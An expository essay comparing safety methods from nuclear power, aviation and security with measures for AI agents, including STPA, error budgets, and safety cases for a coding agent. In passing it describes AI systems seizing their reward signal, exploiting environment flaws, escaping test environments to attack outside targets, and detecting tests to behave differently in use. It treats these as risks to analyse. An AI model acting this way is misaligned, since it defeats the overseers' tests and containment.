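# Whether human strategies for hazardous domains carry over to advanced AI systems

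## The strategies people use in hazardous domains, and what each one assumes

A hazardous domain is an area of work in which a mistake can do severe, irreparable harm, or in which an opponent adapts to the defences, or both. Nuclear power, aviation, research on dangerous pathogens and the defence of computer networks are standard examples. People in these fields have developed many methods to keep harm rare, including spare equipment, sealed buildings, licences, drills and refusal to go ahead. Safety engineers, AI researchers and legislators disagree about how far these methods would work for advanced AI.

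AI agents are AI models that use tools over many steps, for example to run code or send messages. Companies that run them must prevent some failures from happening even once, such as an agent destroying a hospital's records or disabling a power grid. Nuclear reactor operators also have to prevent a failure from ever happening, the escape of a melted core into the surrounding area, and they have decades more practice. Whether AI companies can copy them depends on why the reactor's protections work and whether the same reasons hold for agents.

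In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) measure how close a system comes to never failing by counting its "nines" of reliability. A system that succeeds with probability p has k nines, where k = −log₁₀(1 − p), so a 90% success rate is one nine and 99.99% is four. Each additional nine cuts the chance of failure tenfold. At four nines, a fleet of agents that took 10,000 consequential actions a day would still fail about once a day. For most harms, people can reasonably stop improving reliability at some number of nines, but Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that no number is high enough to justify stopping when the harm is a permanent catastrophe.

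People can remedy some errors that they cannot undo. For example, the owner of a leaked password cannot make it secret again but can change it. An irreparable error is one that people can neither undo nor adequately remedy, such as one that causes a death or spreads a new disease. Hendrycks and Mazeika capture the difference in a rough formula: risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability ÷ ability to cope. A chemical company can use milder chemicals (less hazard), build far from towns (less exposure) and give its workers protective clothing (less vulnerability). If the ability to cope falls to zero, the formula puts no upper limit on the risk. The multiplication signs mean only that the factors interact, so the formula is not suitable for calculating risk.

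A domain is adversarial when someone looks for weaknesses in the defences and changes tactics as the defences change. Flood defence is not adversarial, even though a flood may overtop a wall, because water does not search for the low stretch as a burglar would.

Finally, transfer means that a strategy reduces harm from AI for the same reason that it reduces harm in the field it came from. For example, a long checklist might prevent some AI accidents merely because it delayed a release by a month. That would not be evidence that checklists work for AI for the same reason they work for pilots.

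Whether human strategies carry over to AI can mean two things. It can be about the precautions humans take with AI systems, such as running an agent on a computer with no internet connection. It can also be about how AI agents themselves behave, such as whether an agent asks its user before deleting a database. Evidence for one is not evidence for the other, because people may guard a reckless agent well or leave a cautious one unguarded.

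### Ten strategies and their conditions

The most ordinary strategy is trial and error in small steps. People change one thing, watch what happens and keep what works. Naval aviation developed this way. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, note that aircraft carriers had only a few major changes in nearly 75 years, such as the angled flight deck and the steam catapult, and that navies introduced these slowly. The method works only if the organisation survives its errors, sees them before taking the next step, and can learn something from them about that step. When the next step is large, earlier errors don't teach enough about it. In his encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, the sociologist Charles Perrow gives the example of American utilities, which took over a reactor design from the navy, where it was smaller and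 safer, and enlarged it for economy to a size that he considers unsafe.

Engineering margins allow for the errors that designers expect to make. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996) describes conservative design as a gap between the conditions that designers foresee, including accidents, and the conditions in which equipment fails. Air traffic controllers use distance as a margin, keeping aircraft miles apart so that they can correct a mistake before two collide. To rely on a margin, people have to be able to measure the load and know roughly where failure begins.

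Defence in depth assumes that any single protection may fail, so it uses several layers. A nuclear plant has four physical barriers between the fuel and the public, and five levels of equipment and procedure that protect the barriers. The first level is high-quality design and construction, which should prevent abnormal operation. If that fails, control systems should detect and correct the fault. Dedicated safety systems come next, then emergency measures to limit a severe accident, and finally an off-site response to protect people from any radioactive material that has escaped. The IAEA guidance calls independence between the levels "a key element", and the agency's advice on small modular reactors repeats the point. Plants keep their duplicate safety lines physically apart because a fire or flood can both start an accident and disable the equipment needed to deal with it. Engineers call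 the failure of several protections at once for one shared reason a common-cause failure. Leveson and colleagues use the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, where the failure of one rubber seal led to the failure of its backup, and the existence of the backup had helped to persuade managers that a launch in cold weather was safe.

Containment keeps the hazard inside a closed space. At the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, over half of the reactor core melted, but the containment building prevented a disastrous release, though by Perrow's account the plant nearly lost containment. Designers of a containment building must know how hot and how violent the contents can become. They can also assume that molten fuel will not look for weaknesses in the walls.

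Three of the four failures that combined at Three Mile Island had happened before. Near-miss reporting is meant to catch such warnings by recording events that could have caused serious harm but did not. It assumes that people report honestly, that the technology stays the same long enough for the lessons to apply, and that small failures share causes with large ones. Perrow notes that after a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, the American government counted 17 releases in the United States in 20 years with the same catastrophic potential. Wind, distance or luck had kept each of them from becoming a disaster. But Perrow also shows why such reports need careful reading, because investigators who find conditions A and B after an accident tend to blame them without checking the plants that had both conditions and ran without trouble.

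Outside inspection corrects for an organisation's tendency to judge itself generously. According to Özcan's *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, government agencies in the nuclear, food, pharmaceutical and aviation industries commonly decide how much risk is acceptable, developers must demonstrate that their product meets the standard, and inspectors return repeatedly. This strategy assumes that inspectors can tell a safe plant from an unsafe one, which is harder than it sounds. American safety inspectors visited another Union Carbide plant, in West Virginia, and declared it very safe. Shortly afterwards it had an accident similar to the one at Bhopal, though far milder. The inspectors returned, called it "an accident waiting [to] happen" and fined the company.

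Organisations guard against hostile insiders by vetting people and then limiting what each of them can do. The United States armed forces do not allow one person to be alone with a nuclear weapon. Hendrycks and Mazeika list two principles of this sort: separation of duties, so that no agent can misuse a system alone, and least privilege, so that everyone has only the permissions their task requires. A two-person rule protects against treachery if the two people are unlikely to share a motive and each understands what the other is doing. Such rules also catch honest mistakes. On aircraft carriers, for example, at least three people control the setting of the gear that stops a landing aircraft.

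In attack exercises, people look for a system's weaknesses before an enemy finds them. As a student in the early 1970s, the programmer Philip Zimmermann devised a cipher that he thought no intelligence agency could break. Years later he found the same scheme in textbooks, as a homework problem for beginners in code-breaking. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AI safety mindset*, uses the story to show that designers need outsiders to attack their work because they tend to avoid thinking about its flaws. An exercise is useful if the attackers match the real opponents in skill and persistence, and if the system behaves in the exercise as it will in service.

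One strategy is to ask someone more experienced. At Three Mile Island, the operators followed their training and made matters worse. About two hours into the accident, someone who had just arrived supplied the insight that saved the rest of the core. This strategy assumes that somebody knows more or sees more clearly, and can arrive in time. It also assumes that the person in trouble notices the trouble, which was difficult for the operators because their readings were correct but misleading.

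Lastly, people can decline to act. On an aircraft carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor may call off a landing. Leveson and colleagues explain that the navy can give out this power so freely because an aircraft that does not land stays in open sky, so calling off a landing is nearly always safe. Pilots who break off a landing at a busy airport have less room, and some have come too close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. A whole society can also decline to act, by banning a technology. Perrow holds that people should abandon some technologies, or scale them back sharply, because their worst possible accident is too large. A ban works only if everyone who could break it complies. The Soviet Union, for example, signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons but kept making them in secret.

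| Strategy | How it reduces harm | Condition it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Trial and error in small steps | Errors teach while they are still cheap | Errors are survivable, visible and informative about the next step |
| Engineering margins | Spare capacity absorbs mistakes and surprises | People can measure the load and know where failure begins |
| Defence in depth | Later layers stop what earlier ones miss | The layers do not fail together |
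| Containment | A closed space keeps the hazard from the public | Builders know the hazard's greatest strength, and it does not search for gaps |
| Reporting of near misses | People remove causes before they do serious harm | Small failures share causes with large ones; staff report honestly; the technology stays stable |
| Independent licensing and inspection | Outsiders stop unsafe work | Inspectors can recognise danger and have the power to act |
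| Vetting and two-person rules | No single person can do the harm alone | The people involved have separate motives and understand each other's actions |
| Attack exercises | Friendly attackers find weaknesses first | They match real opponents, and the system behaves as it does in service |
| Asking someone more experienced | Better judgement replaces worse | A better judge exists and is within reach; the asker notices the need |
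| Abstaining or banning | The dangerous act does not happen | Stopping leads to a safe state; for a ban, everyone capable complies |

Some of these strategies work better than others even in the hazardous domains where people already use them. Leveson and colleagues rank redundancy and added protection systems among the least effective and most expensive ways to design for safety. They prefer to remove the hazard, by using a harmless material or by loosening the connections between parts so that one fault cannot spread.

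### Accidents and opponents

Several of the conditions in the table are easy to meet when the danger is a fire and hard to meet when it is a thief. That difference has split protection into two professions, safety, which deals with accidents, and security, which deals with people who intend harm. *The Coupling of Safety and Security* (Bieder and Pettersen Gould, 2020) traces the history of the split. Safety developed within industries such as energy, chemicals and transport to prevent accidents. Until the end of the Cold War, security chiefly meant defending the state against other states, and it concerned civilian companies only as far as they contributed to that defence. Malicious acts became a large part of what managers and regulators of hazardous industries had to consider only after the attacks of 11 September 2001. By then, safety and security each had their own training and technology.

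In a chapter of Bieder and Pettersen Gould's book, Brooks and Coole compare what the safety and security professions teach. Both use the same international standard for managing risk, but a safety officer looks for hazards, while a security officer looks for someone with the intent and ability to attack. Safety measures concentrate on human error and on whether people follow procedure. Security measures aim to deter, delay and detect intruders, and to send someone to stop them.

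Yudkowsky describes the difference as one of logic. A bridge builder has to find a design that stands up, whereas a cipher designer has to find one that defeats every attack an opponent can think of. A cipher's survival so far is only probabilistic evidence that it will survive the next attack. Extra machinery can even weaken a cipher. The reflecting wheel that the Germans added to their Enigma cipher machine scrambled each letter further, but it also guaranteed that no letter ever stood for itself, which helped the code-breakers a great deal.

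Measures that improve safety may weaken security, and vice versa. Stoelinga, Kolb and colleagues write in *The marriage between safety and cybersecurity* that measures that increase safety often decrease security. Karanikas (2018) cites the locked cockpit door as a conflict between the two. The door keeps hijackers out, but in 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot used one to keep his captain out while he flew the aircraft into a mountain. Safety and security also conflict over openness, because safety researchers want to publish what went wrong so that others can learn, whereas security researchers may want to keep the same facts from attackers.

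Layers of protection do not carry over cleanly either. According to Menon and Vidalis, safety engineers' emphasis on diversity and redundancy does not translate well to computer security. Gregoire, in *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security*, finds a similar problem within a single reactor site. The plant's protections against accidents have well-defined levels, but its fences and alarms against intruders are not independent layers, because they only detect or delay an attacker and depend on the same guards to respond.

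Where AI belongs in this division is open to argument. In *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) found some degree of malicious intent in eight of the 92 AI incidents in a public database. That suggests that AI belongs under safety, though the count predates the current generation of agents. Yudkowsky argues that a sufficiently capable AI system would strain its designers much as an opponent does, even if nobody had built it to be one. His central example is AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that maximises a reward signal. Its inventor, Marcus Hutter, imagined that people would train the agent by controlling the signal. One of Hutter's students pointed out that the agent would score higher by taking control of the signal, and it could do so without any part of the design malfunctioning. Nobody can build this idealised agent, so the example shows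 that the problem is possible in principle but is little evidence of how often it occurs in real systems.

### Two theories of why organisations fail

All ten strategies depend on people to carry them out, and accident researchers disagree about how much organisations can achieve. Perrow's normal accident theory, which he developed after Three Mile Island, is the pessimistic view. It concerns systems that are both complex, meaning that their parts interact in ways designers did not foresee and operators cannot readily see, and tightly coupled, meaning that there is no slack in which to stop a fault from spreading. In such a system, small failures will sooner or later combine and defeat the safeguards. Three Mile Island involved four failures, each of which operators could have handled on its own. Perrow calls these accidents normal because they follow from the structure of the system, although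 they may be very rare. He also argues that these systems are hard to manage, because tight coupling calls for fast decisions from the top while complexity calls for judgement by the people nearest the machinery, and an organisation can hardly do both. He does not extend the theory to Bhopal, Chernobyl and *Challenger*, which he considers avoidable accidents in which people made large mistakes.

The rival school began at the University of California, Berkeley, in the mid-1980s. Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that she, Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin started the research and Karl Weick soon joined them. They studied organisations that run dangerous technology for long periods with very few serious accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and called them high-reliability organisations. These organisations dwell on small failures, distrust simple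 explanations, keep close watch on daily operations and prepare to recover from surprises. In a crisis, the people on the spot who know most make the decisions. Williams and Yampolskiy explain that this is meant to escape Perrow's bind by keeping decisions local while training and a strong common culture keep everyone's goals the same. On this theory, organisations can avoid accidents in complex systems by behaving in the right way.

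Leveson and colleagues criticise both Perrow and the Berkeley school. Perrow's classification puts nuclear weapons and aircraft among the systems most prone to accidents, yet no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident in over 60 years, and airliners crash very rarely. He ranks mining low, though it has always been dangerous. They object that the Berkeley school picked organisations with good records and then credited whatever habits it found there. Those organisations also had unusual advantages. La Porte and a colleague had themselves written that the organisations' staff worked with "nearly full knowledge" of the technology, which changed slowly. The aircraft carriers were on peacetime exercises, so a captain could cancel flights in bad weather with few consequences.

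Leveson and colleagues also distinguish reliability from safety, which both schools tend to conflate. The Mars Polar Lander crashed in 1999 although every part did what its specification required, so more reliable parts would not have prevented the crash. Its legs produced a spurious signal when they unfolded, as engineers expected. The software followed its instructions, treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines. I think Leveson and colleagues' criticism of the Berkeley school is the most important for AI, because it shifts attention from an organisation's good habits to whether it understands its technology and whether that technology stays stable.

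### How an AI model becomes an agent

Companies make AI models by training them, a process unlike the way engineers make reactors. A modern language model is a network of many billions of adjustable numbers, which start out random. A training program shows the network enormous amounts of text and repeatedly makes small changes to the numbers so that the network gets better at predicting the next fragment. In later stages, the model answers questions and attempts tasks, people or other programs score the results, and the training program makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Nobody writes rules that specify the model's behaviour, and its developers can read every number and still be unable to say what most of them do.

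The score can differ from what the developers wanted. Williams and Yampolskiy describe learning systems that reach impossibly high scores by exploiting a flaw in their environment. Such a system doesn't break any rule it was given, since the score was its only instruction.

Before release, frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable AI models) give the model tests, observe it on practice tasks inside isolated computers, and pay people to attack it. Some also write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Tests can only sample what a model will do. Williams and Yampolskiy report an experiment by Uesato and colleagues in which random disturbances during training did not reveal serious failures that disturbances chosen by an adversary exposed. The situations in which a system is used can also differ from those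 in which developers trained or tested it, a problem called distribution shift that affects every kind of machine learning.

To turn a model into an agent, a company connects it to an ordinary program that gives it a goal and a list of tools. The model replies with a request, perhaps to open a file or run a command, and the program carries it out and returns the result. This repeats until the task is finished or someone stops it. The agent's permissions therefore limit what it can damage directly. One company may run thousands of copies of the same model at once, and may replace that model within months. By contrast, Leveson and colleagues say that an air traffic controller with 30 years' experience has worked with essentially the same system throughout.

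Companies and governments are already copying the strategies in the table. Developers put agents in isolated environments and run attack exercises. Özcan described AI regulation as resting mainly on companies' own rules and voluntary promises, but legislators have since gone somewhat further. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing and report serious incidents, and a 2025 California law requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state. Neither law requires the kind of licence that a reactor operator must hold. Both use methods from fields where inspectors know what to look for and past incidents are a fair guide to future ones.

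## The case for treating AI as a high-hazard industry

In early October 2026, David Robinson, who had recently left OpenAI after three and a half years, published an essay in The Atlantic that asked AI companies to operate more like nuclear power plants. By his own account, he had overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches and led the drafting of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities. *Ex-OpenAI engineer says AI needs layers of safety, like nuclear plants*, in The Straits Times, reports that he wrote the essay after a summer in which AI agents had escaped from their test environments and attacked outside targets. He blamed such mistakes on how fast people in the industry work, and he wanted redundant safeguards and slow, careful planning so that one person's error could not cause a disaster.

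Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes Robinson as writing that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error". He thought the stakes of each failure were rising as the models became more capable. In an excerpt in Drudge Retort's *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*, he asks for "something much closer to perfection the first time". He added that AI companies do not know how to achieve that, "but other people do".

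Joshua Achiam of OpenAI made a similar complaint five years earlier, about AI safety researchers rather than companies. In a 2021 post he called their wholesale rejection of other fields' safety practices "one of the dumbest mistakes" that a group of otherwise very smart people had ever made. In 2022 he asked for a written specification, hundreds of pages long, of how an AI system should behave in each area of use and how much error people could accept there. In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, Byrnes quotes both posts and disagrees with them, arguing that nobody can write such a specification for an AI whose work nobody has yet imagined.

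People who hold this view fear different things. Robinson fears a loss of control over AI, which he expects to do much more harm than a single reactor meltdown, according to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*. Achiam says he worries that AI could destroy humanity. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) rejects that framing and calls for attention to the harm that AI systems do now. But they all argue that accidents come mostly from the way people, software and incentives interact, that other industries have methods for finding dangerous interactions in advance, and that AI developers mostly neglect these methods and repeat known mistakes. Someone can accept this argument without deciding how dangerous AI will become.

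### Old mistakes in new companies

*Unsafe at Any AUC*, by Kroll and colleagues, adapts its title from Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed*, a 1965 book that attacked car makers for blaming crashes on drivers and roads. AUC, the area under a curve, is a common score for how well a model tells one kind of case from another. Kroll and colleagues argue that a model can have an excellent score and still be part of a system that hurts people. For example, one American health-care model chose patients for extra help by predicting what their treatment would cost. Black patients spend far less on care for the same conditions, so the model underestimated how ill they were. Its developers had worried about bias and still missed the problem, and a more accurate prediction of cost would not have solved it.

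Proponents draw most of their evidence from past disasters. Boeing added a new subsystem to its 737 MAX-8 aircraft and told regulators it had performed well in a military tanker. The airliner's version differed in important ways that nobody explained to pilots, and fatal accidents followed. At Silicon Valley Bank, the risk department ran a stress test and found that a rise in interest rates would badly damage the bank's bond holdings. The department responded by changing its model's assumptions. About two and a half years later, losses on those bonds set off the run that destroyed the bank.

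People also design systems that leave someone else to take the blame. In 2018 an Uber test car failed to recognise a cyclist and killed her, and prosecutors charged the safety driver, whose job was to watch a machine that usually needed no help. Long experience with automation shows that people do this job badly because their attention drifts. Kroll and colleagues see the same arrangement when an AI developer promises "a human in the loop". A nurse who must check a chatbot's advice may be blamed for a bad recommendation they lacked the time or information to catch. Kroll and colleagues also describe AI companies whose safety reviewers cannot stop a release, whose managers justify haste by saying they are in a race, and whose staff treat good scores on standard tests as proof of safety.

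The argument is strongest when applied to managers and employees, because that part does not depend on how neural networks work. An executive facing a launch deadline can overrule a safety engineer at an AI company for the same reasons as at an aircraft maker. If a rule prevents this in aviation, it should also work at AI companies.

The evidence from disasters is weaker than it looks, though. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll and colleagues chose organisations that had failed and then looked for what had gone wrong beforehand. They did not count the many companies that rush their work and discourage bad news without killing anyone, so Perrow's warning about accident investigators applies to them too. Accident researchers also interpret the same disaster differently. Kroll and colleagues present Chernobyl as an accident in which operators followed procedure and no single part failed, while Perrow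 classes it as avoidable.

Kroll and colleagues do not think a company can fix such problems by appointing an official critic. Before the *Challenger* launch, several engineers warned repeatedly about the cold, and managers launched anyway. Experiments on teams have also found that a devil's advocate has little effect when colleagues know the dissent is only a role. The organisation needs to have agreed beforehand that a certain kind of warning would decide the matter, so that nobody has to win the argument again under pressure.

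Large internet companies already do something like this to keep their services running. Their site reliability engineers give each service an error budget, the amount of failure the company will accept in a given period. A service that promises to be available 99.9% of the time may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If it uses up those minutes, the engineers have grounds to delay new features. Executives can usually overrule them, but companies deliberately make this difficult and require a formal review afterwards. Kroll and colleagues offer this as proof that safety discipline can be applied to complex, constantly changing software. They concede that site reliability engineering differs from safety in one respect, because it accepts a chosen amount of failure. An error budget works for downtime because a company can recover from it, but it would not work for irreparable errors.

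### Looking for the accident before it happens

Hazard analysis is a systematic search, before any accident, for the ways in which a system could cause harm. In older methods, analysts work out what would happen if each part broke. In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and John Thomas set out in a 2018 handbook, they instead examine how orders and feedback could go wrong, including when every part works as designed. Engineers use this four-stage method in aviation, railways, car making and defence.

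Suppose a pharmacy chain asks an AI agent to remove duplicate entries from its production database, the live records pharmacists use to fill prescriptions. For this task, the agent has permission to change and delete records.

The analysts begin with losses, which are outcomes that the people involved cannot accept. Possible losses here are a patient receiving the wrong medicine or the chain permanently losing its prescription records. The analysts then work back to hazards, which are states of the system that lead to a loss if other conditions are at their worst. One hazard is that the database has wrong or missing prescriptions while pharmacists are relying on it. They turn this hazard into a rule for the whole design that pharmacists must never work from a database with wrong or missing prescriptions.

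Next, the analysts draw a diagram of who controls what. A manager sets the engineer's deadlines. The engineer gives the agent tasks, approves large changes and can suspend its access. The agent sends commands to the database, which returns error messages and counts of the records changed. The agent then writes the engineer a summary. The diagram already shows a weakness, because the engineer learns what happened to the database only from the agent.

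In the third stage, the analysts ask whether each command in the diagram could be unsafe if nobody gives it, if somebody gives it, if it comes at the wrong time or out of sequence, or if it lasts too long or stops too soon.

| How the order could be unsafe | Agent deletes duplicate records | Engineer suspends the agent's access |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | A cancelled prescription survives in a duplicate, and a pharmacist fills it | The agent goes on deleting genuine prescriptions |
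| Somebody gives it | The agent deletes entries that only look like duplicates | The agent stops halfway through a change and leaves records that contradict each other |
| Wrong time or order | The agent deletes the old entries before it has copied their contents | The deletions have already spread to the backup copy |
| Wrong duration | The agent stops after half the branches, which then disagree with the rest | The engineer restores access before anyone has found the cause |

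The table's last column shows that suspending the agent in the middle of a change can create the hazard the engineer wants to prevent. An unstructured discussion could easily miss this, because suspension seems safe by definition.

In the final stage, the analysts work out why each unsafe order might occur. The agent might delete genuine prescriptions because it has confused the live database with the test copy, which has a similar name. The engineer might approve the deletion because the summary reads "duplicates removed" and 60 other requests are waiting. Those requests might have built up because the manager halved the time for reviews. None of these causes involves a broken part or a malicious agent, and a test of the model alone would reveal at most the confusion over names.

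The chain could address these causes by giving the agent separate passwords for the two databases and sending the count of deleted records straight to the engineer. Better still, a deletion could merely hide a record for 30 days and alert any pharmacist who looks for it. The chain could then undo a mistaken deletion, which fits Leveson's preference for removing a hazard over adding guards against it.

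### What STPA has found in AI so far

Frontier developers' published safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts as ways of identifying risks. According to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025), none describes a structured method such as System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). To see what STPA would add, Mylius applied it to a published sketch of a safety case for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might leak the company's secrets.

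Mylius began with 18 hazards, focused on one, and traced four unsafe orders to their human, organisational and technical causes. For example, a security team might detect a leak but delay the shutdown because the research was urgent and the team lacked the authority to insist. Or a program might order the agent's memory to be wiped, but a bug might leave some of it in place, undetected because nobody had arranged a check. He argues that an unstructured discussion may miss such causes because each depends on a combination of circumstances.

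His study shows that analysts can apply STPA to an AI agent and get specific, checkable results, but not that STPA finds more than other methods. The sketch was not meant to be exhaustive, so finding gaps in it was a modest test, and no second team searched it with another method. Mylius says that other systematic methods might have found the same causes. He also worked on paper, without a company's real system, so he could not measure how much effort the analysis would take or whether it would prevent harm. He proposes a trial in which one or two people at an AI company analyse a single threat, record their hours and compare their findings with those of the company's current process.

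The best evidence about how much work STPA takes comes from Google, which tried it on the reliability of its services. Two engineers worked on it part-time for five months and found defects. They estimated that finding these defects at the start would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The estimate was made in hindsight and concerned ordinary software, but the trial is evidence against the objection that such methods are too slow for technology companies.

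### Lessons for regulators

Most advocates also want outside authorities like those in nuclear power and aviation, because a company can run a hazard analysis and ignore the results. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI, and finds their authors most optimistic about safety regulation within a single country. They recommend that governments decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and require developers to show that they stay below it. They also recommend that one agency with technical expertise oversee a system from development through use. Several authors draw on nuclear liability law, which often makes the plant's operator responsible for harm and requires insurance. Others want companies to decide beforehand which events they must report, so that nobody has to debate the question when an event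 occurs.

Hatz found much less confidence in international control. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which countries would have handed dangerous nuclear activities to an international body. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, which it saw as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Many researchers doubt that an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency would work, because inspectors can find uranium more easily than software, private companies lead AI research, and governments do not agree about the danger the way they did after Hiroshima.

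The optimism about domestic regulation is still largely untested. The works that express it describe frameworks that have proved themselves in nuclear power and propose adapting them, but this does not show that the adapted versions reduce harm from AI. Hatz also selected works that draw on nuclear history to make recommendations, so researchers who think AI companies can learn little from nuclear power were less likely to be among the 43. Her own, more modest conclusion is that the comparison is useful even where the two technologies differ, because it provides concepts and cautionary examples of failed policies, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss.

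One lesson from aviation depends less on the technology. In The Straits Times' *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety*, Hassan Shahidi, head of the non-profit Flight Safety Foundation, explains that international rules direct air accident investigators to find out what happened and prevent it from happening again, rather than assign blame. He thinks AI companies could adopt this approach, along with rigorous testing before use, and urges them not to wait for a catastrophe as aviation did. Alan Tan, a professor of aviation law, points out in the same article that nobody disputes the need for safe aircraft, but people disagree widely about how much priority AI safety should have.

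### Problems that advocates admit

Achiam's specification would state acceptable error tolerances, and the regulators in Hatz's review would set risk thresholds, but the numbers both need may not exist for AI. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) explains how engineers get them for other systems. Identical valves wear out at a rate manufacturers can measure, so engineers can calculate how often a valve will fail. Software fails because of design mistakes rather than wear, and engineers compensate by following stricter rules when writing it the less likely a failure needs to be.

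Khlaaf supports using system safety for AI but thinks that learned models make it hard both to measure failure rates and to verify software. Developers cannot quantify failures that are new and vary from one run to the next, so they struggle to say what rate of failure is tolerable or whether a system meets it. The methods that give engineers confidence in strictly written software, such as mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, do not work for learned models either, because a model's designers decide how it learns but not what it learns.

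Testing alone takes many trials to show that an agent rarely fails. If an agent fails once in 10,000 tasks, the chance that it gets through 30,000 independent tests without failing is 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. A developer therefore needs roughly 30,000 tests without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 10,000. But the result holds only for tasks like those in the tests, and a new version of the model would need new tests. Robinson adds that models are getting better at detecting tests and might behave differently in use.

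STPA avoids this problem because its users do not estimate probabilities. That suits a technology with few accident records, but it leaves a gap in the advocates' programme, since a list of possible causes cannot show a regulator that the risk is below a threshold. Kroll and colleagues, who favour the theory behind STPA, ask whether it needs to change for systems that learn from examples instead of following written instructions. They also warn that an analysis is valid only for the system the analysts chose to diagram, and that a more detailed diagram makes people more likely to assume that a completed analysis means a safe system. Safety documents can become an expensive formality in the same way.

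Khlaaf would address the problem of numbers by having developers limit each assessment to a defined operational design domain, a term from self-driving cars for the conditions in which a system is meant to work. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city in the rain. Aviation authorities likewise certify a particular aircraft design rather than vehicles in general. The pharmacy chain's agent would need its own assessment before it changed prescription records, even if the same model had already passed one for drafting letters. This makes each assessment manageable but requires a new one for every use, and developers sell these models largely on the promise that customers can use them for almost anything.

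## The case for rebuilding the strategies before using them on AI

Some safety engineers think AI companies should adopt the strategies of hazardous industries but work out the details anew for AI. A reactor operator can show an AI company which questions to answer before it starts something dangerous, but the operator's own answers will be of little use because they depend on well-understood physics and long records of how pumps and valves fail.

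The safety case, a written argument that a system is safe, is the clearest example because AI companies have already borrowed it. Specialists from older industries support the idea but object to how AI researchers have applied it.

### The parts of a safety case

Suppose a hospital wants to show that its new lift is safe. The claim is that the lift will not fall with people inside. The context is the conditions in which the claim has to hold: this building, at most ten passengers and a service every six months. The evidence includes strength tests on the cables and records of brake trials. The argument, which connects the evidence to the claim, is that each cable can hold a full lift alone and that a brake grips the rails if every cable breaks.

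A good case also records defeaters, which are doubts about its own argument. For example, damp might corrode all the cables at once. The hospital must then either withdraw the claim or answer the doubt, perhaps by showing that the brake works without any cable.

People often leave out the argument linking evidence to a claim because the link seems obvious to them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) points to an AI safety case that does this. The case goes from the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack straight to the evidence, with no reasoning in between. A reader cannot tell why a model that failed some hacking tests would also fail with better tools or a more patient user.

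Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965. Other industries have since adopted them, including health care, car making and high-rise building management. Feakins and colleagues explain that safety cases are part of a style of regulation where the regulator sets a goal and the company argues that its design meets it. The alternative is a checklist of features that every design must have.

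To write a useful checklist, regulators must already know which features make a design safe, and they usually learn this from years of accidents. When a technology is new, nobody has that experience, and the company knows more about its design than any inspector. A safety case requires the company to write down what it knows and to prove that the design is safe. But the company is then arguing for its own product, so the method needs inspectors skilled enough to find flaws in the argument. Feakins and colleagues therefore object to a proposal by AI researchers to turn safety cases into fixed standards, which would bring back the checklist.

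### A safety case for a coding agent

The context of this case is a hypothetical company that wants an AI agent to fix bugs in its software, which warns doctors about dangerous drug combinations. The agent will work on a copy of the code, on an isolated computer with no internet connection or patient records. An engineer will read every change, and automatic tests will run before any hospital receives it.

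The top claim needs a standard of safety. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes the standard in aviation, where the worst failures must be so unlikely that engineers don't expect even one in the lifetime of all aircraft of one type. The company could adapt this and claim that the agent should not be expected to cause a death for as long as the company uses this version of it.

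Three claims support the top one:

1. The agent cannot affect anything outside its isolated computer. The evidence is the computer's network settings and the results of attack exercises. OpenAI runs exercises of this kind on its own training environments. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it describes having teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet from inside.
2. No dangerous change gets past the engineers and the tests. For evidence, the company plants known faults in the agent's work and counts how many the engineers and the tests catch.
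3. The agent does not try to get around the isolation or the review. The evidence is its behaviour in tests, the records of its training and the logs of its earlier work.

The argument is that the agent can do harm only by acting outside its computer or through the code it hands over, and that isolation prevents the first and review prevents the second. The company still needs the claim about the agent's own behaviour, because its evidence about isolation and review comes from trials, which are weak evidence if the agent behaves differently in real use.

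Some invented numbers show how much depends on the argument. Suppose the agent makes 200 changes a month and one in 1,000 would stop a vital warning from appearing, which comes to 2.4 dangerous changes a year. The engineers miss 5% of the planted faults and the automatic tests miss 10%. If their misses are unrelated, only 0.5% of faults get past both, and a dangerous change reaches hospitals about once in 83 years. But if the tests also miss every fault that the engineers miss, 5% get past both, and a dangerous change reaches hospitals about once in eight years. Both calculations use the same miss rates, so to justify the 83-year estimate, the company has to explain why engineers and tests would miss different faults.

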